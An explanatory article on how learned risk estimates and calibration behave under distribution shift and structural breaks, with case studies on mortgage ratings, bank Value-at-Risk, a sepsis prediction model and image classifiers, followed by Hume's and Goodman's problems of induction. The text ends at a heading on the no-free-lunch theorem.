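# Learned risk estimates under distribution shift and structural breaks, and what calibration can guarantee about unprecedented events

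## What a risk estimate learned from past data assumes

A learned risk estimate is the probability that a statistical model, fitted to records of similar events, assigns to a future event. Banks use such estimates to price loans, insurers to set premiums, and hospitals to decide which patients to watch closely. People usually judge an estimate by its track record. For example, a bank's 2% risk rating looks sound if about one in fifty of the loans given that rating went bad. Such a record can stay good for years and then fail, because it reflects the conditions under which the bank collected it. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the cases the model is now applied to. Events with no precedent in the data are the extreme case, and much of the dispute in this field is about what mathematics can still guarantee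 for them.

### From past cases to a probability

A hypothetical lender records only whether each borrower is salaried or self-employed and whether they later defaulted. Of its past borrowers, 80% were salaried, and 1% of those defaulted. The other 20% were self-employed, and 6% of those defaulted. The overall default rate was therefore 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. The lender estimates a new applicant's risk of default as the past default rate for the applicant's group, 1% or 6%.

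More elaborate models do much the same with more inputs. A model takes the recorded features of a case, x, and returns an estimate, f(x), of the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the draft textbook *Uncertain*, Roth describes the ideal as a function f* whose value at each x is the average outcome among all cases with exactly those features. He describes this goal as typically out of reach. The lender can count outcomes when there are thousands of borrowers in only two groups. But hardly any two borrowers match on income, age, postcode and forty other fields, so a modeller picks a family of functions (logistic regressions, say, or neural networks) and selects the member with the smallest average squared error, (f(x) − y)², on the past cases. Modellers use squared error because the single number that minimises it over any set of cases is the average outcome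 in that set.

A fitted model averages past outcomes over cases that the modeller has chosen to treat as alike. Using it to estimate the next applicant's risk also assumes that the old average still holds. David Hume argued that experience cannot justify this kind of assumption without circular reasoning.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, the event occurs in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). The lender's two-group model meets it because 1% of the applicants rated at 1% default, and 6% of those rated at 6% do. A cruder model that gives every applicant the overall default rate of 2% is also calibrated, but it can't help a loan officer choose between two applicants.

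Squared error does distinguish the two models. Roth shows that it splits into a calibration error, the average squared gap between each estimate and the frequency among the cases that received it, and a remainder called refinement error. The constant model scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the two-group model scores 0.0192. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the difference of 0.0004 comes entirely from knowing how people earn their living. The gain is small because employment predicts little about any one borrower. Someone who knew in advance who would default would score zero.

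Calibration also depends on which groups a predictor separates. The constant 2% estimate is four points too low for the self-employed, an error that cancels out only in the overall average. The better model may have similar errors within its groups. Suppose half of the self-employed are builders, who default at 10%, and half are dentists, who default at 2%. The 6% estimate is then right for the self-employed as a whole but wrong for both trades, and comparing it with the overall default rate of applicants rated at 6% would not reveal the error.

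Roth's remedy is to choose a collection of groups beforehand and require the average estimate to match the average outcome inside each of them. An algorithm can do this by repeatedly finding the group with the worst mismatch, weighted by its size, and shifting every estimate in that group by the gap. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process has to stop. If the collection contained every possible subset of cases and the tolerance were zero, only the ideal f* would pass. In practice the tolerance has to loosen as groups get smaller, because small groups supply little data. In Roth's definition the squared gap inside a group may be as large as α/μ, where μ is the group's share of all cases and α is a constant that the modeller sets. If α = 0.0001, the average estimate for the self-employed, at 20% of borrowers, may be off by 2.2 percentage points, and the average for a group that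 makes up 1% of borrowers by 10 points. The definition sets no limit for a group that makes up one borrower in ten thousand, because the permitted gap is 100 points.

Measured calibration error also depends on how finely a checker groups the estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event is certain when X lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and impossible otherwise. A constant estimate of one half is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the estimate instead rises slightly with X, from just under one half to just over. Each value of X then has its own estimate, and at each estimate the event either always happens or never does, so the average gap between estimate and frequency jumps from zero to one half. A checker who groups the estimates into two bins, below and above one half, still finds almost no gap. For models with continuous outputs,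 they prove that no method can give a useful upper bound on the error measured without bins that holds for every distribution, however many cases it uses.

Calibration across a fixed set of bins is easier to secure. If a modeller replaces the estimates in each of K bins with the frequency observed there among n past cases in total, the expected calibration error is at most √(K/(2n)). For the lender's two groups and 10,000 past loans, this is one percentage point. The bound is cautious because it covers every possible distribution, and at default rates as low as these the actual error would usually be much smaller. It also assumes that the next loans come from the same distribution as the 10,000. Calibration depends on both the predictor and the distribution, so a predictor can lose it from one year to the next without being changed.

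### Exchangeability and the kinds of shift

Exchangeability is the weakest common form of the assumption that the future resembles the past. It means that past and future cases have the same joint probability in any order. If each past case and the next one were written on cards and shuffled, a person who saw all the cards could not tell which one came last. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite set of records.

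Exchangeable cases need not be independent. A standard example is Pólya's urn, which Angelopoulos and colleagues include as an exercise. A player draws a marble at random and puts it back with extra marbles of the same colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next, but the sequence is still exchangeable. The lender's loans would likewise be correlated but exchangeable if a single coin toss had determined the state of the economy for all of them, past and future. If the economy can change between the last recorded loan and the next one, the loans are not exchangeable.

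Exchangeability can fail in several ways, which affect a model's estimates very differently. Suppose the lender opens an online channel that attracts freelancers, and the mix of salaried and self-employed borrowers goes from 80/20 to 50/50. Salaried borrowers still default at 1% and the self-employed at 6%, so the overall rate rises to 3.5%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Both of the two-group model's estimates remain right, and its average prediction rises to 3.5% along with the default rate. The constant model still predicts 2%, so it understates the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

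Suppose instead that the mix stays at 80/20 and salaried defaults rise to 4%, perhaps because a large employer has started to cut hours. The overall rate is now 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 6% = 4.4%, while the model's average estimate is still 2%. This is conditional shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. The applications look just as they did before, so the lender can't detect the change by studying them. It needs target labels, meaning true outcomes observed under the new conditions, and loans take time to go bad. Even with those outcomes, the lender could misread the model's squared error, which rises from 0.0192 to 0.0427. Only about 0.0007 of the new figure is calibration error. The rest would remain if the lender corrected its estimate for salaried applicants to 4%, because defaults are now more common and just as hard to predict for individual borrowers.

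Under label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. In the lender's original data, 40% of defaulters were salaried and 60% self-employed, against roughly 81% and 19% among those who repaid. If the overall default rate doubles to 4% and both of these profiles stay the same, the default rate rises to about 2.0% among the salaried and 11.5% among the self-employed, so both of the lender's estimates are too low. The relation of outcome to input has changed here too, but the odds of default have risen by the same factor in both groups, so multiplying the model's odds by about 2.04 corrects both estimates. No single factor would correct both after the rise in salaried defaults, because that rise left the default rate of the self-employed unchanged and took the salaried share of all defaulters from 40% to 73%.

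| Situation | Salaried share of borrowers | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Overall default rate | Average of the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 80% | 1% | 6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 1% | 6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Label shift | 79% | 2.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Conditional shift | 80% | 4% | 6% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

Which kind of shift has occurred depends partly on what the forecaster records. In the earlier example of builders and dentists, if builders go from half of the self-employed to three quarters, the default rate of the self-employed rises from 6% to 8%. A lender that records trades sees a covariate shift and does not need to change its estimates, but one that records only "self-employed" faces a conditional shift with no warning in its data. Assuming pure covariate shift therefore means assuming that the inputs are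 complete, and few forecasters can be confident of that.

A structural break is a lasting change, at a particular time, in the process that generates the data. Any of the shifts in the table can happen this way. For example, if the default rate among salaried borrowers rises from 1% to 4% in March and stays there, that is a structural break. A single bad month is not a break because it doesn't last, and a slow drift over ten years is a distribution shift but not a break because it has no single date.

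### Prediction sets and coverage

A forecaster can issue a prediction set, which is a range or list of possible outcomes, instead of a single forecast. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building these sets from any model's past errors. Its basic form, split conformal prediction, takes only a few steps.

Suppose the lender wants to forecast each borrower's income over the coming year. It fits a model of any kind to some of its past borrowers, uses the model to forecast income for 99 held-out past borrowers, and sorts the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th error, say 6,000 dollars, as its margin. Each new borrower's interval is then the model's forecast plus or minus 6,000 dollars. In general, with m held-out cases and a permitted miss rate α, the margin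 is the error at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, in the sorted list.

If the new borrower is exchangeable with the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. This coverage guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, though a bad model makes large errors and so gets wide intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of the data.

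The method can fail to give a useful interval when data are scarce or the coverage target is strict. With only eight held-out borrowers, a 90% margin would have to be the ninth smallest error. There are only eight errors, so the method returns an interval that contains every possible income. A finite interval requires at least 99 exchangeable past cases for 99% coverage and at least 9,999 for 99.99% coverage.

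Coverage, like calibration, is an average over cases, so it can change when the mix of cases changes. The $6,000 margin might cover 95% of salaried borrowers, whose incomes are steady, but only 70% of the self-employed. If 80% of borrowers are salaried, overall coverage is 90%. It falls to 82.5% if only half are salaried, even though no individual has become harder to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar two-group example to explain why the basic method fails under covariate shift. The group with small errors is over-represented in the past data, which makes the margin too narrow.

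For yes-or-no outcomes, average coverage can hide nearly everything of interest. Suppose every applicant gets a prediction set containing only "repays". In the lender's original data, this set has 98% coverage and misses only the 2% of applicants who default. After the default rate among salaried applicants rises to 4%, coverage is still 95.6%. A lender with a 95% target would still meet it in a year when its overall default rate had more than doubled.

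### Risk, uncertainty, and gray and black swans

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He wanted to explain profit. A firm can insure against a measurable chance and treat the premium as an ordinary cost, so he reasoned that lasting profit must be a reward for bearing uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example illustrates the difference. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, while the chance of drawing yellow could be anything from zero to two thirds, and many people would rather bet on red.

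As long as its loans are exchangeable, the lender faces risk in Knight's sense, because it can estimate the probability of default by counting defaults among its many past loans. It can't estimate the probability that salaried defaults will quadruple next year in the same way. Anyone willing to name betting odds on that does have a probability in the Bayesian sense, and it may be well worth having. But there is no observed frequency to check its calibration against, at least until the same forecaster has made many comparable judgments and seen how they turned out.

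A gray swan is an event that people know is possible but that does not appear in the data. For example, the lender's data may cover ten calm years and include no depression in which a third of salaried borrowers default, although everyone knows that depressions happen. Its model would still estimate their risk at 1% throughout such a year. The lender could improve on that estimate by using other evidence, for instance the histories of other countries or an account of how layoffs lead to missed payments. Unprecedented losses can also have familiar causes. When losses have a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate averages and totals, a familiar cause may produce a record loss far larger than any in the data.

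A black swan is a consequential event that the forecaster's model did not include as a possibility, or to which it assigned no meaningful probability. The name comes from the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the term its present use in *The Black Swan* (2007). For the lender, a black swan might be a government decree that suspends all repayments for a year. The suspended loans would be neither in default nor on track for repayment, and the lender's records have no code for them. A prediction set can contain only outcomes the forecaster listed, so even the set with both "repays" and "defaults", which has a nominal coverage of 100%, excludes a suspended loan.

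Taleb argues that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, since the slaughter that surprises the turkey does not surprise the butcher. People can therefore classify the same event differently. Commentators have called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan or a gray one, while Taleb called it white because he considered a global pandemic certain to happen eventually. By the definitions above, it was at most a gray swan for an epidemiologist, and a black swan for any airline whose demand model did not allow for closed borders.

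## How calibrated estimates have failed when conditions changed

Risk estimates can fail badly even when nothing unprecedented happens. Before 2007, lenders knew that house prices could fall and traders knew that calm markets could turn volatile, but their models drew mostly on data from years when neither had happened. Other models failed because people used them at a new hospital or with a new scanner, or because people acted on the estimates. Some had never been accurate enough for their purpose, and their failures are easy to mistake for the effect of a change in conditions.

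### Correlated defaults: mortgage ratings before 2008

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the monthly payments on a large pool of home loans. Its creators divide it into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out everything below it, so the top tranche can earn the best rating, AAA, even when many of the loans are risky. In the 2000s, banks also pooled lower tranches, often rated BBB, from many such securities and sliced the new pool in the same way to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies rated large parts of these AAA as well.

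The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) compares the default probabilities in CDO Evaluator, the model the rating agency Standard & Poor's used for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) in June 2006, with the defaults by July 2009 of American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed three-year default probability | Share in default by July 2009 | Realised ÷ assumed |
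|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

Few securities of this kind had defaulted, so S&P scaled the default rates of corporate debt to fit the limited data. The agencies also had few records of how high-risk mortgages performed when house prices stagnated or fell.

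Errors of this size can arise even when the estimate for every loan is right. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default in a year, and a tranche loses money only if at least 16 of them default. If the loans default independently, the tranche loses money in about one year in 27,000. Now suppose that one year in ten is bad for all the loans, and that each loan has a 23% chance of default in a bad year and a 3% chance in any other. The average is still 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%, so the single-loan estimates remain calibrated over the long run. But the chance of at least 16 defaults in a bad year is about 97%, so the tranche loses money in nearly one year in ten.

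Pooling such tranches does little to spread the risk. In this example, the correlation between the defaults of any two loans is only about 0.08, but the correlation between two tranches from different pools that face the same bad years is about 0.96, because each tranche almost always fails in a bad year and almost never in a good one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which ran the official US inquiry, described the same problem in the real market. Bankers had expected good loans in one region to offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country wherever risky mortgages were concentrated.

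The agencies could have found this out beforehand. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency simulated defaults on the mortgages themselves, out of curiosity, and recorded how often BBB tranches failed together. They told MacKenzie that the correlation was about 0.8, while the usual method of rating these CDOs assumed about 0.3. They weren't responsible for this type of CDO and thought their own method simplistic, so they never wrote it up. Yet the agencies did trace losses back to the underlying debts when they rated CDOs made of other corporate CDOs.

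Correlation was only part of the failure, because the risks of single loans had changed too. House prices had fallen since 2006, unemployment had risen, and lenders had loosened their standards. By the end of 2009, 4.58% of all American home mortgages were in foreclosure, a rate without precedent since the Great Depression. Analysts' judgment may also have made the ratings less accurate. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned. MacKenzie doubts that laxer rating standards can explain most of the gap in the table. Other researchers had estimated that the share of a typical subprime security rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2007, a small change compared with errors of a hundredfold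 or more.

It is hard to prove from these defaults alone that the BBB estimate was miscalibrated, because the tranches failed together and so amount to nearly a single observation of a housing bust. An average default probability of 0.488% would be correct if a bust on this scale came once in 115 three-year periods, or about 345 years, and no BBB tranche defaulted in between. The Great Depression makes such a long interval hard to believe, but that evidence comes from economic history, and S&P's default records were far too short to settle the question.

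### Volatility: banks' Value-at-Risk in the crisis

Banks had much more data on their daily trading results. A bank's 99% Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the trading loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the daily VaR figures of five large US banks with their actual trading results. For most of the banks, the data run from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which the paper dates from June 2007.

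Before then, losses almost never exceeded VaR at most of the banks, whose VaR figures were about twice as large as needed. Part of the excess arose because the banks counted fees and commissions in their trading results but not in their VaR. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct 99% VaR would produce two or three breaches, and a 10% rate means 25. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported 16 breaches at the Swiss bank UBS in one quarter of 2007, when fewer than one would be expected. They were the bank's first since 1998.

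Over the whole period, however, only one of the five banks had a breach rate that differed significantly from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run frequency would have passed the other four. Their VaR had been too high for years and then too low for months, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested whether breaches were independent of one another. Every bank failed this test over the full period because nearly all the breaches had come in the crisis.

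The banks' method explains much of the delay. Three of the five used historical simulation, in which a bank applies each past day's market movements to its current positions and takes the loss exceeded on 1% of those days as its VaR. The five banks' histories covered one to five years, with an average of about three, or 750 trading days. In a window of that length, VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss, so about eight days of exceptional losses must enter the window before VaR fully reaches the new range. Banks also updated their market histories about a month late on average. At the two worst-performing banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses.

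A model that reacts faster would have done better. O'Brien and Szerszen fitted GARCH models, which forecast the next day's volatility from recent swings, to each bank's past profits and losses. In the crisis, these models still had too many breaches, but fewer than the banks' own VaR, and the breaches did not cluster. But the models overreacted to large one-day shocks, and because they used only a bank's total profit or loss, they could not be used to identify which positions carried the risk.

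Before the mortgage market collapsed, a study of six large US banks had already found the same combination of excessive caution and clustered breaches in VaR after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Regulators have since added capital rules that use a past period of market stress, but *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) reports that the banks' own VaR estimates were overly conservative again once the crisis had passed.

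### A new setting: the Epic sepsis model

A model can also fail as soon as it is used in a new place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a logistic regression that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

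*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis scores on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. It found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. It measures only how well a model ranks patients, so halving every score would make calibrated estimates too low without changing the AUC.

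The model had problems that the change of hospital did not cause, although its failure looks like distribution shift. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), reports that the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but called that definition imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. The model had learned to predict something other than what doctors wanted to know. It also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score could only reflect that suspicion.

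Performance also varied by setting. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second version performed better at every site.

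To catch 60% of sepsis cases, even the better model needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more alarms. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 individual alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The model did worst at the two large referral hospitals, which had more complex patients and higher rates of sepsis.

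The improvement is real, but it is hard to attribute to local retraining alone. All four sites had retrained the model, so the study did not test the second version without retraining. Epic had also changed the type of model and the outcome it learned to predict. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version as trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of infection with failing organs. Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3 to decide which patients had sepsis, which may explain part of the second version's lead.

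### New inputs: neural networks and unfamiliar images

Covariate shift can occur when a hospital replaces its scanners or when laboratories stain tissue differently. The lender's two-group model stayed calibrated under covariate shift because it had plenty of data on each group, but a neural network that has never seen an image from the new scanner has to extrapolate. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that networks that were well calibrated on familiar data could become badly overconfident as new data grew less similar to it. Researchers have looked for remedies since then.

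In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks to see which remedies for miscalibration work. They used shifts that occur in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides stained with a different protocol and photographs from new locations. They measured the calibration error of each network's most probable answer and the squared error of all its probabilities.

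One standard remedy is temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant, T, before the conversion. Raising T makes the network less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. The modeller chooses T to fit held-out images from the old data, and that value may be too low for new images.

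For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for choosing T, about one for every ten. This improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks and worked at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift. In several tasks, though, it made calibration worse on the original kind of image.

Arithmetic explains why this trade-off is common. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images from the old scanner and 75% of images from the new one, and its average confidence is the same on both. If that confidence is 90%, it matches the network's accuracy on the old scanner but is 15 points too high for the new one. If it is 80%, it is 10 points too low for the old scanner and 5 points too high for the new one. The two gaps add up to at least 15 points unless the network is less confident on the new images than on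 the old ones.

Two approaches helped with both kinds of image. One was to adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, to the task. Networks built this way were better calibrated, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. The other was to use an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Ensembles probably help in part because the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images, which makes the averaged prediction less confident.

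Combining the two gave the best results overall. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging made the ensemble better calibrated on shifted images, but on most tasks scaling after averaging worked better for images of the original kind. The texture pictures that had helped single networks often made ensembles worse, so a remedy that works for one system may not work for another. These patterns come from eight sets of images and don't limit how large the error could be on a new set.

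### Predictions that change behaviour

A model's predictions often help cause the change in conditions, although in all of these examples the change could in principle have happened without them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, which holds that relationships estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions, which make their outcome more likely, from self-negating ones, which make it less likely.

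When people use a model with parameters θ, the cases that follow come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. Perdomo and colleagues call the model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected error on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on data from D(θ) would not change it. Its predictions are then calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, which may differ from those in the original data.

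Suppose the lender, whose self-employed borrowers default at 6%, starts charging riskier borrowers more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default, so the default rate becomes 6% plus 0.4 times the lender's estimate. The lender first estimates 6%, and 8.4% of the borrowers default. It retrains, raises its estimate to 8.4%, and sees a default rate of 9.4%. If it keeps retraining, the estimate settles at 10%, because 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. The estimate is calibrated again, but the lender's pricing has raised the default rate by two thirds.

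Retraining would not settle if the factor were above 1 instead of 0.4, because each new estimate would raise defaults by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues work out conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point, and under which the error there is close to the lowest achievable. The estimate with the lowest error can still be miscalibrated. In the lender's case, an estimate of 10% gives an average squared error of 0.09. An estimate of zero is six percentage points too low, but its error is only 0.06 because it keeps interest rates down and fewer people default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it learning when error falls because the model fits the world better, and steering when it falls because the model's predictions change what happens.

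Medical predictions are often made to help prevent the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a timely estimate of a patient's risk of illness, which doctors use to prevent it. If they succeed, the records show a high-risk patient who did not become ill. If a hospital retrained its model on those records without including the treatment, the model could assign such patients a low risk.

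Sepsis alerts can also have the opposite effect. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the second version's accuracy. They think the effect was limited because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model was introduced, and because the old model had already been triggering alerts.

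Mortgage ratings may similarly have altered the loans they described. Traditional buyers of BBB tranches took about a week to analyse a security before buying it, which gave lenders a reason to avoid bad loans. The ratings made it profitable to pack these tranches into CDOs, and by 2005–06 CDOs were buying about 90% of them. CDO managers often had less than a day to examine a security, and had to buy something to earn their fees. MacKenzie considers it plausible that lending standards fell partly for this reason, but he leaves it as a hypothesis because it remains unclear how much of the rise in defaults came from weaker lending and how much from falling house prices.

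## Hume's problem of induction and its counterpart in learning theory

The rating agencies, banks and hospitals all applied frequencies from past cases to new ones, and in hindsight people can name much of what had changed. David Hume raised a more general problem in the eighteenth century. In his view, no argument can establish that an observed frequency will continue, even when nobody knows of any change. The no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical counterpart in machine learning, and some philosophers read it as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism.

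### Hume's argument

Hume gives an example of a learned risk estimate in *Of the probability of causes*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He supposes he has learned from long observation that nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea return. When he sees another twenty leave port, he expects nineteen to come back and one to be lost. He holds that this step from past to future comes entirely from habit and not from any argument.

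He gives his reasons in an earlier section, *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*. Nothing about a ship considered by itself implies that it will return, so the expectation has to come from experience of other ships. But experience covers only past voyages. To reason from those to the next one, a person must also assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Hume considers two ways to support this assumption and rejects both. A demonstration, like a proof in geometry, would make the opposite inconceivable, but anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature. The other way is to argue from experience that nature will probably stay uniform because it has been uniform so far. But every argument from experience already assumes that the future resembles the past, so this one is circular.

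The argument still fails if it claims only that induction will probably succeed. Everyone accepts that induction sometimes fails, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that we can also suppose, without contradiction, that it is not even likely to succeed.

Hume argued that we cannot justify induction by inferring lasting powers from past effects. Someone might reply that bread has always nourished people, so it must have a power to nourish that will work again tomorrow. Hume answered that past meals show at most that those particular loaves had the power at that time. If someone adds that such powers have always persisted, he can ask why they should continue to persist, and he can ask the same of any further appeal to past experience.

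Hume returned to the argument in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748). He observed that the hidden nature of things, and with it their effects, may change "without any change in their sensible qualities". In learning theory, this is conditional shift. Learning theorists have since proved that unlabelled data alone cannot provide a guarantee against it.

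Hume thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and said that in practice he was quite satisfied on this point. His argument doesn't make a change in the course of nature any more probable. It applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and to a pool of subprime mortgages, so a lender can't use it to decide how much capital to hold.

### A thousand trials without a failure

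Suppose a machine has run 1,000 times without failing. If each run fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and less than 5% for any larger p, so statisticians take 0.3% as a 95% upper bound on the probability of failure. After n trials without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

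Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead. It assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n trials with k failures, the probability that the next trial fails is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The two figures are compatible because, on Laplace's assumption, the average value of p given the record is 0.1%, and there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.3%.

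Both calculations assume that p is constant, and the 1,000 runs can't show that p will be the same on the next run. Suppose the manufacturer switches to a weaker part after the 1,000th run and the chance of failure rises to 10%. The results of the first 1,000 runs are equally likely with or without the switch, so an analyst who gave this scenario a probability of 1% before the first run should still give it 1% after the last. The same would be true for any number of runs before the switch. If the analyst's estimate without the switch is 0.1%, the overall estimate for the next run is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%, which is double the estimate without the switch.

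The analyst could also try to estimate the chance of a structural break from the record. If 1,000 runs have had no breaks and each run has the same chance of one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% per run. At that limit, the chance of at least one break in the next 1,000 runs is 95%, while the rule of succession puts it at about one half. Both calculations assume that the chance of a break stays constant, so Hume's question applies to the breaks themselves.

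### Goodman's grue

Hume treated the uniformity of nature as a definite claim that nobody can prove. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even someone who accepts it still doesn't know what to predict. His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a given future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue.

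The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame explain that someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise.

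A structural break has the same form. In February, the hypothetical lender's records fit the claim that salaried borrowers default at 1%. They fit equally well with the claim that the rate is 1% on loans made before March and 4% on later ones. The second claim looks contrived in February, but it may turn out to be true.

Slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society describe a real case from chemistry. Every sample of xenon tested before 23 March 1962 had failed to react with anything. That record fitted both the claim that xenon never reacts and the odd claim that it fails to react in tests before 23 March 1962 but reacts in tests from then on. That evening, Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and got the first reaction. He had used a new substance, and xenon had not changed, so the closest match among the kinds of shift is a change of inputs.

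Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe learning theory's answer to Goodman as Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. This favours "green" over "grue", at least for people who already use the words "green" and "blue". However, the simplest hypothesis can be false. Deng and Varzi mention models that use arrest records to decide where to send police. More patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, so the simplest explanation of the records is that the neighbourhood has more crime. A model may never account for the more complicated explanation that its own forecasts led to some of the arrests. A forecaster who always prefers the simpler hypothesis will also keep predicting no break until one has happened.

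### The no-free-lunch theorem

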